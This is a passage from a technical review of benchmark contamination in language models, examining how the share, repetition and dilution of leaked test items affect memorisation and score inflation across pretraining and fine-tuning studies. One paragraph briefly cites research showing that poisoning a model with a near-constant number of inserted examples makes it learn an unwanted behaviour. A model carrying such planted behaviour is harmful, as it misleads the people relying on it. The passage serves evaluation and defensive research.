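Let m be the capacity used for biographies, and let q be how often each fact comes up within the biographies. All the facts are equally frequent, so each stored bit lowers the loss on biographies by the same amount, q, until the model has stored all H bits of information in them. Web text is different because it contains some very common patterns and many rare ones. The first units of capacity reduce its loss a lot and later ones less and less. Gu and colleagues describe this with a power law, as is usual for the relationship between model size and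 loss. The total loss is then

L(m) = p [C₁ + q(H − m)] + (1 − p) [C₂ + A(M − m)^(−α)]

where C₁ and C₂ are the losses that no amount of capacity can remove, and A and α describe the web text (this A is unrelated to the one in the curve above).

Now suppose that all the capacity is serving web text, and move one small unit of it to the biographies. The loss on biographies, weighted by their share, falls by pq. The weighted loss on web text rises by (1 − p)αA M^(−α−1). The move is worthwhile only if the first amount is larger than the second, so the critical share satisfies

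p / (1 − p) = αA / (q M^(α+1))

When p is small, the left side is almost equal to p, and the critical share is proportional to 1 / (q M^(α+1)). Below it, the best predictor stores nothing about the biographies, however long training lasts. Above it, web text gets a fixed amount of capacity,

M₀ = [αA(1 − p) / (pq)]^(1/(α+1))

and everything beyond M₀ goes to the biographies until all of them fit. The amount stored therefore bends sharply upwards at the critical share but does not jump straight from nothing to everything.

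To test the power law, Gu and colleagues made some biographies much more frequent than others within a mixture that was 1% biographies. For each model size, they looked for the frequency at which recall fell below 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152. A separate fit to the loss on web text gave α = 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, reasonably close to the measured value.

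Suppose the critical share is 1% for a model with 100 million parameters. For a model with a billion parameters and the same biographies, the measured exponent gives a critical share of 1% / 10^1.152, or 0.07%, and the predicted exponent gives 0.05%. A tenfold increase in size lowers the critical share by a factor of 14 to 19.

The formula is less accurate for comparing the two main experiments. The larger model had 5.9 times as many parameters and four times as many biographies. Applying the measured exponent to the smaller model's threshold of 25% to 30% gives a threshold of about 15% to 18% for the larger model, but that model still recalled almost nothing at 30%. The theory assumes a fully trained model, and the larger model was probably far from that, since it saw each biography only about 75 times in that run. Still, the formula is better for estimating the direction and rough size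 of the effect than for calculating a safe share for a particular model.

### The same share can be harmless or potent

The critical share of 25% was divided among 320,000 biographies, so each one accounted for only about one token in 1.3 million, even though the total sounds far above any realistic contamination. In the smallest model that Bordt and colleagues trained, a question with 36 copies took up about one token in 1.4 million, and accuracy on such questions reached about two thirds of the maximum possible gain. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but a percentage means little without the number of items it covers.

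The formula depends on the number of biographies, S, through q. If all biographies are equally frequent, q is proportional to 1/S, so fewer biographies mean a lower critical share. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model by discarding some of the biographies and repeating the rest more often, keeping the share at 20%. Accuracy was 0.4% with all 1.28 million biographies, 1.2% with 800,000 and 40% with 720,000, so the model learned far more when almost half of the biographies were removed.

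If a smaller fraction c of a benchmark leaks at the same share p, each leaked item has more copies on average and is therefore more likely to be memorised. The whole score can still be inflated less, because fewer items contribute to it.

### Capacity and incentive

*The Contamination Paradox* applies similar reasoning to benchmarks, with the proportion of benchmark tokens in the pretraining data as the dose and performance on the benchmark as the response. The strength of the dose's effect varies with model size. According to the paper, memorisation requires both capacity (the number of parameters) and incentive (how much memorising the test data would reduce the training loss relative to everything else the model could learn).

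Some experiments find large effects from leaked test sets, and others find little or none. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained nearly perfect scores with a few hundred copies of the MATH test set, while Bordt and colleagues found that contamination could have almost no effect on models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, as leading commercial models usually are. Memorising a test set lowers the average training loss more when the test set is a larger share of the data, and that share differs enormously between these cases. A hundred copies of the MATH test set made up 2% of the training data of Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model, but would make up less than 0.001% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size that Wei and colleagues cite for Llama 3.

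Larger models have more capacity, which can offset the fall in share. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times as many parameters trains on ten times as much text, so the share made up by a fixed number of copies falls by a factor of ten. Under Gu and colleagues' power law, the critical share falls by a factor of at least 14, so the same copies should have a slightly larger effect. This agrees with Bordt and colleagues' finding that four copies produced a larger gain in larger models. If only the amount of text grows, the share falls but the critical share does not, and the effect should weaken.

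However, capacity and incentive can't be the whole explanation, because they depend on what is in the training data, not on its order. Wei and colleagues kept the model size and the share constant in their timing experiments, yet the final model had memorised texts from the last quarter of training but not from the first.

### Three changes in one

Suppose that a fine-tuning set consists of 100 test items, with batches of 10, and the developer trains for ten epochs. Each epoch takes 10 steps. If the developer adds 900 clean examples, each item still appears ten times, but three things change:

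- The test items fall from all of the training examples to 10%, so they contribute a smaller part of the total loss.
- An epoch now takes 100 steps, so the model trains on more clean examples between two exposures to the same item.
- The whole run grows from 100 steps to 1,000.

Gu and colleagues changed all three together in their comparison at 400 exposures. So did Wei and colleagues, who inserted the same texts, including test sets, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The texts made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. On nearly all tasks, memorisation in their 8-billion-parameter models increased more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. This is good evidence that dilution reduces memorisation, but it can't show which of the three changes is responsible.

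In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the gap between exposures. They pretrained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on web text and inserted examples of an artificial task, comparing tokens according to an arbitrary order. In one condition, a single example appeared in every batch. In the others, 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples appeared together, at intervals of the same number of batches. The overall share and the total number of examples were the same in every condition, but wider gaps led to a higher loss on the task.

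The task has a general rule that a model can learn, so this is evidence about retention, not specifically about memorised items. Huang and colleagues observed the process directly in a simpler setting, with small networks and a mixture of regression tasks. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task each time it appeared and forgot it before it next appeared, while wider networks retained enough to build on.

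They attribute the loss to interference, in which updates from common data overwrite what the model has learned from rare data. In the language models, they measured how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that improves the inserted task, where 0 means no alignment and 1 or −1 means complete alignment. The average was 0.10 for a model with 20 million parameters, though it varied widely between batches, and almost exactly zero for a model with a billion. Larger models may therefore memorise from a smaller share partly because other data overwrites less of what they have learned, as well as because they have more capacity.

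The content of the other data also matters. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on mixtures in which useful biographies made up an eighth of the tokens and appeared 100 times each. When the other seven eighths described a very large number of other invented people, the models stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge per parameter than models trained on the useful biographies alone. When the rest repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, there was no loss. The share, the gap between exposures and the length of the run were the same in both mixtures, so none of them can explain the difference.

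The models learned almost nothing from the varied filler, since most of the people in it appeared once or never. Stored filler is therefore unlikely to have used up the models' capacity, and interference seems a better explanation. More exposures also recovered most of the lost knowledge. After 1,000 exposures, the stored knowledge was only 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without filler. In contrast, Gu and colleagues found that 3,000 exposures achieved nothing at a share of 20%. Their web text contained much more for the model to learn, so the capacity argument is more convincing there.

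Allen-Zhu and Li also found that placing a special token at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss of stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Benchmark questions often have a distinctive format, which might act as a similar marker and make them easier to memorise in a varied mixture, but the experiment did not test this.

The gap between exposures can be measured in training steps or in clean tokens. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps between exposures but leaves the number of clean tokens unchanged. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences at shares of 20%, 40% and 80%, so the amount of clean text seems to matter more than the number of steps. The forgetting experiments described earlier isolate one part of the run's length, the clean training after the last exposure.

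### Does the critical share apply to fine-tuning?

Memorisation still depends on the share when training starts from a pretrained model. Gu and colleagues continued training a partly pretrained model with a billion parameters on web text, with 2.56 million biographies making up 20% of the mixture. After 64 billion tokens, the model recalled 0.4% of the facts. When they halved the number of biographies but kept the share at 20%, it recalled 33%. But the length of this run and the variety of its data are typical of pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

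In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, two copies of a test item make up one example in 5,000. That is over 200 times the threshold frequency of a single biography for Gu and colleagues' smallest model, and the threshold should be lower for the much larger models that people usually fine-tune. If these pretraining results transfer even roughly to fine-tuning, a leaked item in an ordinary fine-tuning set will almost always be above the threshold.

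Huang and colleagues show that, in their simplified setting, common data produces only weak updates once the model has learned it well. A pretrained model already predicts many clean fine-tuning examples well, so these should interfere less with memorisation of the test items than web text does early in pretraining. Clean examples that teach new facts or an unfamiliar format would interfere more.

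Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) test this directly in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, using facts instead of benchmark items. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on questions it could not answer, diluted with questions it always answered correctly. Every run lasted ten epochs with batches of 16, which gives the step counts below.

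| New facts | Known facts added per new fact | Share of new facts | Steps per epoch | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 100% | 31 | 100% |
| 500 | 1 | 50% | 63 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 100% | 188 | 98% |
| 500 | 10 | 9% | 344 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 50% | 375 | 92% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 9% | 2,063 | 48% |

At a 9% share, the model recalled 97% of 500 facts but only 48% of 3,000, so the share alone does not predict recall. Recall falls steadily as the epochs become longer, as we would expect if the gap between exposures is the main influence. But the number of facts and the total length of the run also change, so the table can't prove that the gap is the main influence.

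A lack of capacity probably did not cause the drop to 48%, because the same adapter recalled 98% of the 3,000 facts when it trained on them alone, and the model could already recall the added facts. A long run does not lower recall by itself either. When Pletenev and colleagues added ten rewordings of each new question instead of ten known facts, the run was just as long and recall was 99%, although each new fact also appeared many more times in training. They conclude that known facts slow the learning of new ones but do not prevent it, so more epochs would probably have closed much of the gap.

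Other fine-tuning evidence also suggests that the number of exposures matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that when data was randomly ordered, whether a model learned an unwanted behaviour depended mainly on the number of inserted examples, not their share. The comparison with test items is imperfect, because the inserted examples all teach one pattern, whereas each test item has its own answer. Still, a low share of test items in a fine-tuning set is only weak evidence that the model won't memorise them, especially if the developer trains for many epochs.

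## What happens when test items are a small part of a fine-tuning set?

Only a few fine-tuning experiments use real benchmark items and directly set their share of the training data. Memorisation was substantial in these experiments, at shares between 5% and 17%. One of them came close to varying the share while keeping the number of exposures fixed, and diluting the test items removed about a third of the score inflation.

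### Three exposures, with and without clean data

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, wanted to know whether rewriting a benchmark's questions protects it against contamination, so they needed models that they had contaminated themselves. They took ten open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters and fine-tuned all the parameters of each one on five benchmarks, one benchmark at a time. They did this in two ways:

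- In the mild recipe, they repeated the benchmark three times, mixed it with 20,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction-following data set, and trained for one epoch.
- In the intensive recipe, they trained on the benchmark alone for three epochs.

Sun and colleagues present the mild recipe as a simulation of careless contamination and the intensive one as a simulation of cheating. In both, the leaked fraction c is 100% and the model trains on every test item three times (k = 3), so the main difference is p, the share of test items in the fine-tuning data. In the intensive recipe, p is 100%. In the mild recipe, the 1,172 school science questions of ARC-Challenge make up 3,516 of 23,516 training examples, counting repeats, so p is 15%. For the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the count is 3,957 of 23,957, or 17%.

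The table shows the average rise in accuracy across the ten models, in percentage points, with the smallest and largest rises in brackets. The questions in MMLU are about academic knowledge, those in TruthfulQA are about common misconceptions, and those in RepliQA are about invented people, places and events.

| Benchmark | Items | Share in mild recipe | Inflation, mild | Inflation, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
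| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 15% | 5.2 (0.9 to 9.6) | 11.2 (2.2 to 40.4) |
| MMLU (20 subjects) | 1,000 | 13% | 6.9 (2.3 to 15.6) | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.8) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 11% | 18.1 (4.2 to 30.2) | 29.6 (13.1 to 53.5) |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 17% | 11.5 (0.8 to 37.1) | 17.7 (3.3 to 54.7) |
| RepliQA | 1,000 | 13% | 26.5 (0.8 to 83.1) | 38.4 (1.9 to 92.9) |

The intensive recipe inflated scores more than the mild one in all 50 combinations of model and benchmark. The averages were 21.1 and 13.6 points, so a share six to nine times smaller still left about two thirds of the inflation. The size of the difference varied widely. For Yi-1.5-6B, the intensive and mild recipes added 7.1 and 7.0 points on MMLU, but 40.4 and 8.1 on ARC-Challenge. The 40.4-point gain seems to be real rather than a misprint, because Sun and colleagues separately report how many answers changed after contamination, and that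 figure is about as high as a gain of this size would require. Without this model, the ARC-Challenge averages are 7.9 points for the intensive recipe and 4.8 for the mild one.

The choice of model made a bigger difference than the recipe. In the mild recipe, Falcon3-10B gained less than a point on RepliQA and Yi-1.5-34B gained 83. Qwen2.5-32B is almost as large as Yi-1.5-34B but gained only 34, so size does not explain the difference. Yi-1.5-34B is the clearest case of memorisation in these experiments. It gained 92.9 points in the intensive recipe, so it must have started at 7.1% or lower, and general knowledge is little help with RepliQA's questions about invented people. Three exposures were enough to take it above 83% when test items made up 13% of the fine-tuning set.

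On the other benchmarks, it is less clear how much of the inflation comes from memorisation, because Sun and colleagues compared each contaminated model with the same model before fine-tuning and held out no test items. Their measure of inflation would therefore include any gains from learning the answer format or from training on the OpenOrca examples.

We can work out from their figures how many questions a model gained and how many it lost. If g is the percentage of questions that went from wrong to right, and l the percentage that went from right to wrong, then g − l is the inflation and g + l is the percentage of answers that changed. On TruthfulQA, g was 19.4 in the mild recipe and 30.4 in the intensive one, while l was about 1 in both, so almost all of the difference in inflation comes from newly correct answers. On GSM8K, g was higher in the intensive recipe (22.0 against 18.4) and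 l was lower (4.3 against 6.8), so about 2.5 of the 6 points between the recipes come from fewer questions going from right to wrong. Perhaps the clean examples changed how the models write out solutions, which matters on GSM8K because the scoring program looks for the final number after a fixed marker.

### What else differs between the two recipes?

The learning rate does not explain the gap. Sun and colleagues set the peak rate at 0.00001 for the three multiple-choice tests and 0.00003 for GSM8K and RepliQA. For each benchmark, they used the same peak and linear schedule in both recipes, without weight decay. Every run completes the schedule, so in both recipes the model sees the test items at about half the peak rate on average.

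The recipes differ in how much training surrounds the exposures. For ARC-Challenge, the mild run is almost seven times as long as the intensive one. If the examples were in random order, a model in the mild recipe trained on about 5,000 clean examples after its last exposure to a typical test item. In the intensive recipe, it trained on only about 600 further examples, all of them test items. The weaker effect in the mild recipe could therefore come from forgetting as well as from competition with the clean data during learning. Sun and colleagues also list three batch sizes, so batch size may differ between some pairs of runs.

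The five benchmarks make up different shares of the fine-tuning set in the mild recipe, but score inflation doesn't rise steadily with share. TruthfulQA has the smallest share and the second-largest inflation. The benchmarks differ too much in difficulty and format to isolate the effect of share, and training on the open-ended ones used three times the learning rate.

Clean data also makes some side effects of contamination harder to see, so a model with a badly inflated score can look almost normal on other text. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity on Alpaca, another instruction data set, to check that the models had kept their general abilities. They concluded that perplexity stayed largely unchanged, but training on RepliQA alone raised it from 9.2 to 15.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the mild recipe it rose only to 9.7, even though the model's RepliQA score went up by 54 points.

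### A 5% share over ten epochs

Spiesberger and colleagues used a smaller share of test items and many more exposures. They replaced 500 of 10,000 clean examples from the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3 with duplicates of murder mysteries from MuSR. The benchmark has 250 mysteries, and they made four duplicates of each mystery in one half, so p = 5%, c = 50% and r = 4. They trained for ten epochs in batches of 64, so k was 20 after five epochs and 40 at the end.

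The training set had three versions: one clean, one with exact duplicates and one with semantic duplicates. A semantic duplicate is a new story generated from a mystery's logical outline after parts of the outline were altered. It has the same murderer, who can be identified by the same reasoning. The three models were base models, which had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 50% and 56% before fine-tuning.

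Each cell below gives accuracy on the seen half, then on the held-out half. The clean runs did not train on either half.

| Model | Epoch | Clean | Exact duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 5 | 56.3 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 55.5 | 58.1 / 56.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10 | 52.5 / 51.0 | 75.5 / 51.2 | 69.4 / 62.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 59.5 / 53.8 | 71.9 / 58.5 | 59.4 / 59.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 60.4 / 59.0 | 99.2 / 65.6 | 73.6 / 68.9 |
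| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | 55.4 / 56.4 | 99.5 / 73.6 | 70.4 / 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10 | 62.3 / 63.3 | 100.0 / 75.0 | 77.6 / 74.7 |

With exact duplicates, Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on seen items was 14.8 points above the clean run at epoch 5 and 23.0 points above it at epoch 10. The difference for Qwen3-8B grew from 12.4 to 38.8 points. Qwen3.5-9B had memorised almost every seen item by epoch 5. At that epoch, the three models showed 34%, 31% and 99% of the largest possible gain over the clean run, although they had received the same dose. A share of 5% does not prevent memorisation when the model sees each item dozens of times.

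Almost half of the growth in Olmo-3-7B's gap between epochs 5 and 10 came from a 3.8-point fall in the clean run's accuracy on seen items. The epoch-5 models are snapshots from the middle of a ten-epoch run, when the learning rate was still about half its peak. A run planned for five epochs would have ended with a lower learning rate and might have given a different result.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether the differences were significant by comparing the models' accuracy on the same items. This accounts for variation between items, but not for variation between training runs of the same model. The change in Olmo's accuracy in the clean run suggests that variation between training runs could amount to several points.

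### Why do held-out items improve as well?

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on both halves of the benchmark. At epoch 10, accuracy on the held-out half was 11.4 points above the clean run for Olmo-3-7B, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The Olmo result is the least certain because its p-value is 0.037 and the clean run's held-out accuracy fell from 57.4% at epoch 5 to 51.0% at epoch 10. Compared with the clean run at epoch 5, the gain is only 5 points.

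In every mystery, the model has to weigh the means, motive and opportunity of two suspects, so practice on one helps with the rest. A semantic duplicate changes the story of a seen mystery but keeps the logic, so training on it encourages the model to learn the method rather than the wording. Training on four identical copies can instead teach the model to recall an answer. This would explain why exact duplicates brought Olmo-3-7B up to 75.5% on seen items but left it at 51.2% on held-out items. However, the difference between exact and semantic duplicates on held-out items was not statistically significant (p = 0.084), and in the Qwen models both kinds helped about equally at epoch 10.

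As in the MuSR runs described earlier, the gap between seen and held-out items therefore understates the inflation. If a fraction c of the benchmark leaks, the inflation of the whole score is

inflation = c × (gain on seen items) + (1 − c) × (gain on held-out items)

where both gains are relative to a clean run. With semantic duplicates, this gives about 14 points for Olmo-3-7B, 12 for Qwen3-8B and 13 for Qwen3.5-9B at epoch 10. The gaps between seen and held-out accuracy in the same models were only 7, 5 and 3 points.

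It is debatable whether the held-out gain should count as contamination. A held-out mystery has no duplicate in the training data, so the model has only practised on similar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues point to related work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who call this training on the test task. The experiments did not include a model trained on 500 newly generated mysteries that duplicate no test item. If its accuracy rose just as much, the cause would be practice on the format rather than duplication. The experiment with similar non-duplicate texts does not settle this, because those texts came from post-training data in which Spiesberger and colleagues found no problems like MuSR's.

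Some of the gain may also come from a skill the model learns from worked solutions. In separate LoRA runs on duplicates alone, Spiesberger and colleagues had stronger models write out the reasoning for each answer. With exact duplicates, Olmo 3 reached 87.1% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning and 82.5% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did. If Olmo 3 were only memorising answers, the quality of the reasoning would not affect its score.

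### Is 5% a realistic share?

Spiesberger and colleagues chose the share of duplicates to match a rate they had estimated in real training data. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for texts similar to benchmark items, and had a language model judge which matches were semantic duplicates. For MBPP, 40% of the matches they sampled from the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates. That is 4 training examples in 10,000 for each test item, so duplicating 125 items at this rate makes up the 5% total. The per-item rate is far above the critical mixing ratio found in pretraining.

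They call the estimate conservative, partly because the judge missed some duplicates they had identified by hand. But there is little basis for applying it to MuSR, because they found no natural duplicates of MuSR, and short Python tasks are much more likely to recur by chance than long murder mysteries. The natural duplicates also matched the test items less closely than the artificial ones did. About 43% of those for MBPP posed a different problem that the same algorithm solves, and another 23% posed a more general problem. The artificial mysteries kept the solution and the reasoning intact, so each one probably had a larger effect than a natural duplicate would.

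The search shows that developers cannot rely on ordinary filters to keep the share of semantic duplicates near zero. Most filters look for matching strings of words. The best single method removed 6.5% of the duplicates of CodeForces programming contest problems, and all the methods together removed 11%. For MBPP, all the methods together removed 0.6%.

Spiesberger and colleagues also found a real leak of exact duplicates in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the last stage of its post-training. The data contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's 1,000 test puzzles. If each appeared once, they would make up about 0.3% of the 169,000 prompts. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak is the likely cause of the rise, but reinforcement learning can also improve reasoning, and there was no run without the leaked puzzles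 for comparison. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

### Do the gains carry over to related benchmarks?

Spiesberger and colleagues paired each benchmark with a control to test whether the gains reflect a broader skill. For MuSR they used TrueDetective, the set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scores little better than chance, so Olmo 3's flat score in the 5% experiment is again weak evidence against a broader skill. Qwen3-8B's score on the puzzles rose somewhat after training on semantic duplicates, which suggests that some of what it learned was useful elsewhere.

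The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, which tests science rather than logic puzzles, so a flat score on it is weak evidence about reasoning. The best control was HumanEval, a set of Python problems that was paired with MBPP and tests nearly the same skill. Olmo 3 scored 55.3% on HumanEval, which left room for the score to rise or fall, and training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised it to 67.0%. The gain therefore carried over to the control in the one case where the control was both relevant and sensitive, so the evidence for purely shallow generalisation is weaker than the flat scores suggest.

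The MBPP runs, which used only duplicates, also show that the kind of duplicate can matter. Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 16.6 points on seen items and 2.4 on held-out items, while semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2. The standard errors are about 3.4 points, so only exact duplicates show a clear gap between seen and held-out items. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles had little effect, and one version with new categories, shuffled clues and new wording lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points on both seen and held-out items. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the puzzles and their worked solutions differed too much from the originals.

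These runs cannot be the 100% case in a comparison with the 5% mixture, because the MuSR runs used LoRA on the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3, at eight times the learning rate used for Olmo-3-7B in the mixture.

### A mixture of vision-language benchmarks

Similar results exist for models that answer questions about images. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two such models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on a mixture of 11,280 questions from six benchmarks. RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, made up about 6.7% of the mixture, and MMStar, a broader test of visual reasoning, about 13.3%. These shares count only the items of the benchmark under test. The rest of the mixture came from the other benchmarks and included no ordinary training data.

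Park and colleagues also trained the models on each of the two benchmarks alone. They used one to three epochs, the usual range for such models, and four methods: LoRA, and standard fine-tuning of three sets of parameters. The table gives accuracy after three epochs, averaged over the four methods, with k = 3 in both conditions.

| Model | Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Trained on benchmark alone | Trained on mixture |
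|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | RealWorldQA | 52% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | RealWorldQA | 70% | 89% | 85% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | MMStar | 38% | 53% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MMStar | 62% | 96% | 97% |

Both models gained about 4 points less on RealWorldQA when it was part of the mixture. Dilution did not reduce the inflation on MMStar, and LLaVA gained almost three times as much from the mixture as from MMStar alone.

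This result does not show that a lower share increases memorisation. Park and colleagues adjusted the learning rate to make sure scores rose, so the two conditions may have used different rates. LLaVA also took only about 12 steps per epoch on MMStar alone, compared with 88 on the mixture, and may have needed the extra steps to adapt to this kind of question. MMStar's questions come from earlier benchmarks, so the mixture may also have contained second copies of some questions.

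There is good evidence that the gains come from memorisation, even though every test item was in the training data. Park and colleagues used an image generator to change each picture so that a different answer became correct. A road sign might show a new speed limit, for example. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL scored 70% on the original RealWorldQA questions and 71% on the altered ones. After three epochs on the mixture, with only its language model trained, it scored 88% on the originals and 48% on the altered questions. Better visual reasoning would have raised both scores, but a model that remembers the old answer will get the altered question wrong.

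Park and colleagues also added the 765 RealWorldQA questions to 665,000 instruction examples and trained LLaVA for one epoch, so test items made up about 0.1% of the data and the model saw each one once (k = 1). Accuracy was 51.8%, close to the clean model's 52.1%. Because the share and the number of exposures were both low, we can't tell from this result which of them kept the score from rising. The comparison used 440 questions, so it could also have missed a gain of a few points. Accuracy on the altered questions fell from 56% to 50%, so the model may still have retained something from the test items.

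### No sweep of the share

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a larger share by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. Test items made up 27% of the 13,735 examples. Average accuracy was 53.3%, which was 10.8 points higher than the 42.5% reached after training on 15,000 clean examples from the same source. The gain ranged from zero on AMC23, a mathematics competition on which the clean model already scored 77.5%, to 18 points on the harder AIME25. Because the clean run used a similar amount of data, the comparison allows for ordinary improvement from fine-tuning.

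These experiments differ in their models, benchmarks, exposures and learning rates, so their results should not be placed on one curve. A brief literature search found no fine-tuning study that compares several shares of test items while holding exposures fixed. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a mixture of mathematics problems and general instruction data, but with the share fixed at 10%. Scaria and colleagues compared several shares, but of corrupted answers rather than test items.

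The two recipes of Sun and colleagues come closest to a proper sweep of the share of test items, but they provide only two points per benchmark. A proper sweep would vary only the amount of clean data and keep the test items, the number of exposures and the learning rates the same. It would also need a run without test items at each length, because clean data can change a score by itself, as it did for Olmo-3-7B.

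## How many repetitions or epochs does it take to memorise a test item?

Memorising a test item can take anywhere from three exposures to well over a hundred. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, three were enough for Yi-1.5-34B to learn most of the answers in RepliQA. A small model trained on private data could reproduce fewer than half of the email addresses and phone numbers it had seen 150 times (50 times in each of three epochs). The number depends on the item, the model and the timing of the exposures.

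### A budget of 500 training examples

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *Contamination Budget*, studied what someone can achieve with a limited number of contaminated examples, which can cover many test items once or a few items many times. The budget was always 500 examples and the test set had 500 items, so if each leaked item was repeated r times, the leaked fraction c was 1/r. The training data contained all 500 items at one copy each, 50 items at 10 copies, five at 100 copies and one at 500 copies.

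They fine-tuned nine open chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using LoRA, a learning rate of 0.0004, batches of eight and one epoch. Two of the four tasks were solving anagrams and adding numbers of up to nine digits. The other two were multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question) and MedMCQA (four-option questions from medical entrance exams).

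For an item i that the model first gets wrong, let f_i(r) be 1 if the model answers it correctly after training on r copies, and 0 if not. The number of repetitions that fixes the item for good is

r*_i = min { R : f_i(r) = 1 for every r ≥ R }

The words "for every" are needed because a model may get an item right after a few copies and wrong again after a few more. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues illustrate this with four MMLU-Pro questions, whose r* values for Llama 2 7B were 2, 7, 10 and 20. If all items had the same r*, the best use of a budget b would be to train on b/r* items, r* times each, starting with the items most likely to come up.

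Measuring r* for a whole benchmark would require training on the same items at every number of copies. Here the items changed with the number of copies, so the main results are averages. The table shows how often the models answered items correctly after fine-tuning, counting only training items that they got wrong before fine-tuning. Difficulty is the proportion of 11 models that failed the item, and each fifth holds 100 of the 500 test items.

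| Copies of each item | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different items in the training set (average) | 500 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Anagrams, easiest fifth | 46% | 61% | 45% | 86% | 81% | 100% |
| Anagrams, hardest fifth | 8% | 9% | 25% | 20% | 89% | 84% |
| Addition, hardest fifth | 6% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| MedMCQA, hardest fifth | 14% | 33% | 30% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
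| MMLU-Pro, hardest fifth | 6% | 16% | 22% | 25% | 33% | 0% |

With 100 copies, accuracy on the hardest anagrams reached 100%, but on MMLU-Pro it did not exceed 50% at any difficulty or number of copies. One copy had no clear effect on either multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy with one copy was 6% to 10% on MMLU-Pro across the five difficulty levels, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and 9% to 27% on MedMCQA, where guessing gives 25%.

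The values on the right-hand side of the table are based on very few cases. At 60 copies the training set has only one or two items per difficulty level, and an item counts only if the model first got it wrong. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues do not report the number of cases, but many of the values at high repetition are exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests only a few cases each. The zeros for addition and MMLU-Pro are therefore poor evidence that these items are hard to memorise. The anagram result is more convincing because accuracy on the hardest fifth was at least 84% in all four conditions from 40 copies upwards.

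Every training example was also a test item, so p was 100% throughout. An ordinary fine-tuning set also contains clean examples, and the dilution experiments described earlier suggest that memorisation would then take more repetitions.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend giving priority to repetition over the number of items. This suits someone who needs reliable answers to particular items, but it is a poor way to raise the score on a whole benchmark. If a model initially gets all 100 of the hardest anagrams wrong, training on one copy of each would correct about eight. Ten copies each of ten items would correct two or three, and 100 copies of a single item would correct one. The same holds for the hardest fifth of the other three tasks. A leak that covers the whole benchmark once can therefore inflate the score more than a leak of the same size that repeats a few items, even though the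 model memorises each item less securely.

### Are harder items harder to memorise?

On anagrams, harder items needed more repetitions. The correlation between difficulty and accuracy was −0.98 with one copy and stayed at −0.9 or stronger up to nine copies. Addition showed a similar but less regular pattern. The two multiple-choice benchmarks showed no consistent relationship. On MedMCQA, for example, the correlation with five copies was +0.83. Each of these correlations is based on only five points, one per difficulty level. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice questions were all rather difficult, which left little variation to detect. They write in the abstract that more difficult items need more repetitions, but in the results they describe difficult items as "only slightly harder to fix".

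The strong correlations at low repetition may reflect skill at the task more than memorisation. Training on hundreds of different anagrams teaches a model something about solving them, and this should help most with short, easy words. At 40 copies or more, when the models were more likely to have memorised the answers, the correlation on anagrams was no longer consistent, and at 40 copies it was positive.

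Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that counterfactual memorisation, the difference that training on an item makes to performance on it, was highest for texts of intermediate difficulty. A model predicts easy texts well without having seen them, so training on them adds little. The hardest texts, many of them badly formatted or in a foreign language, remained hard to predict even after training.

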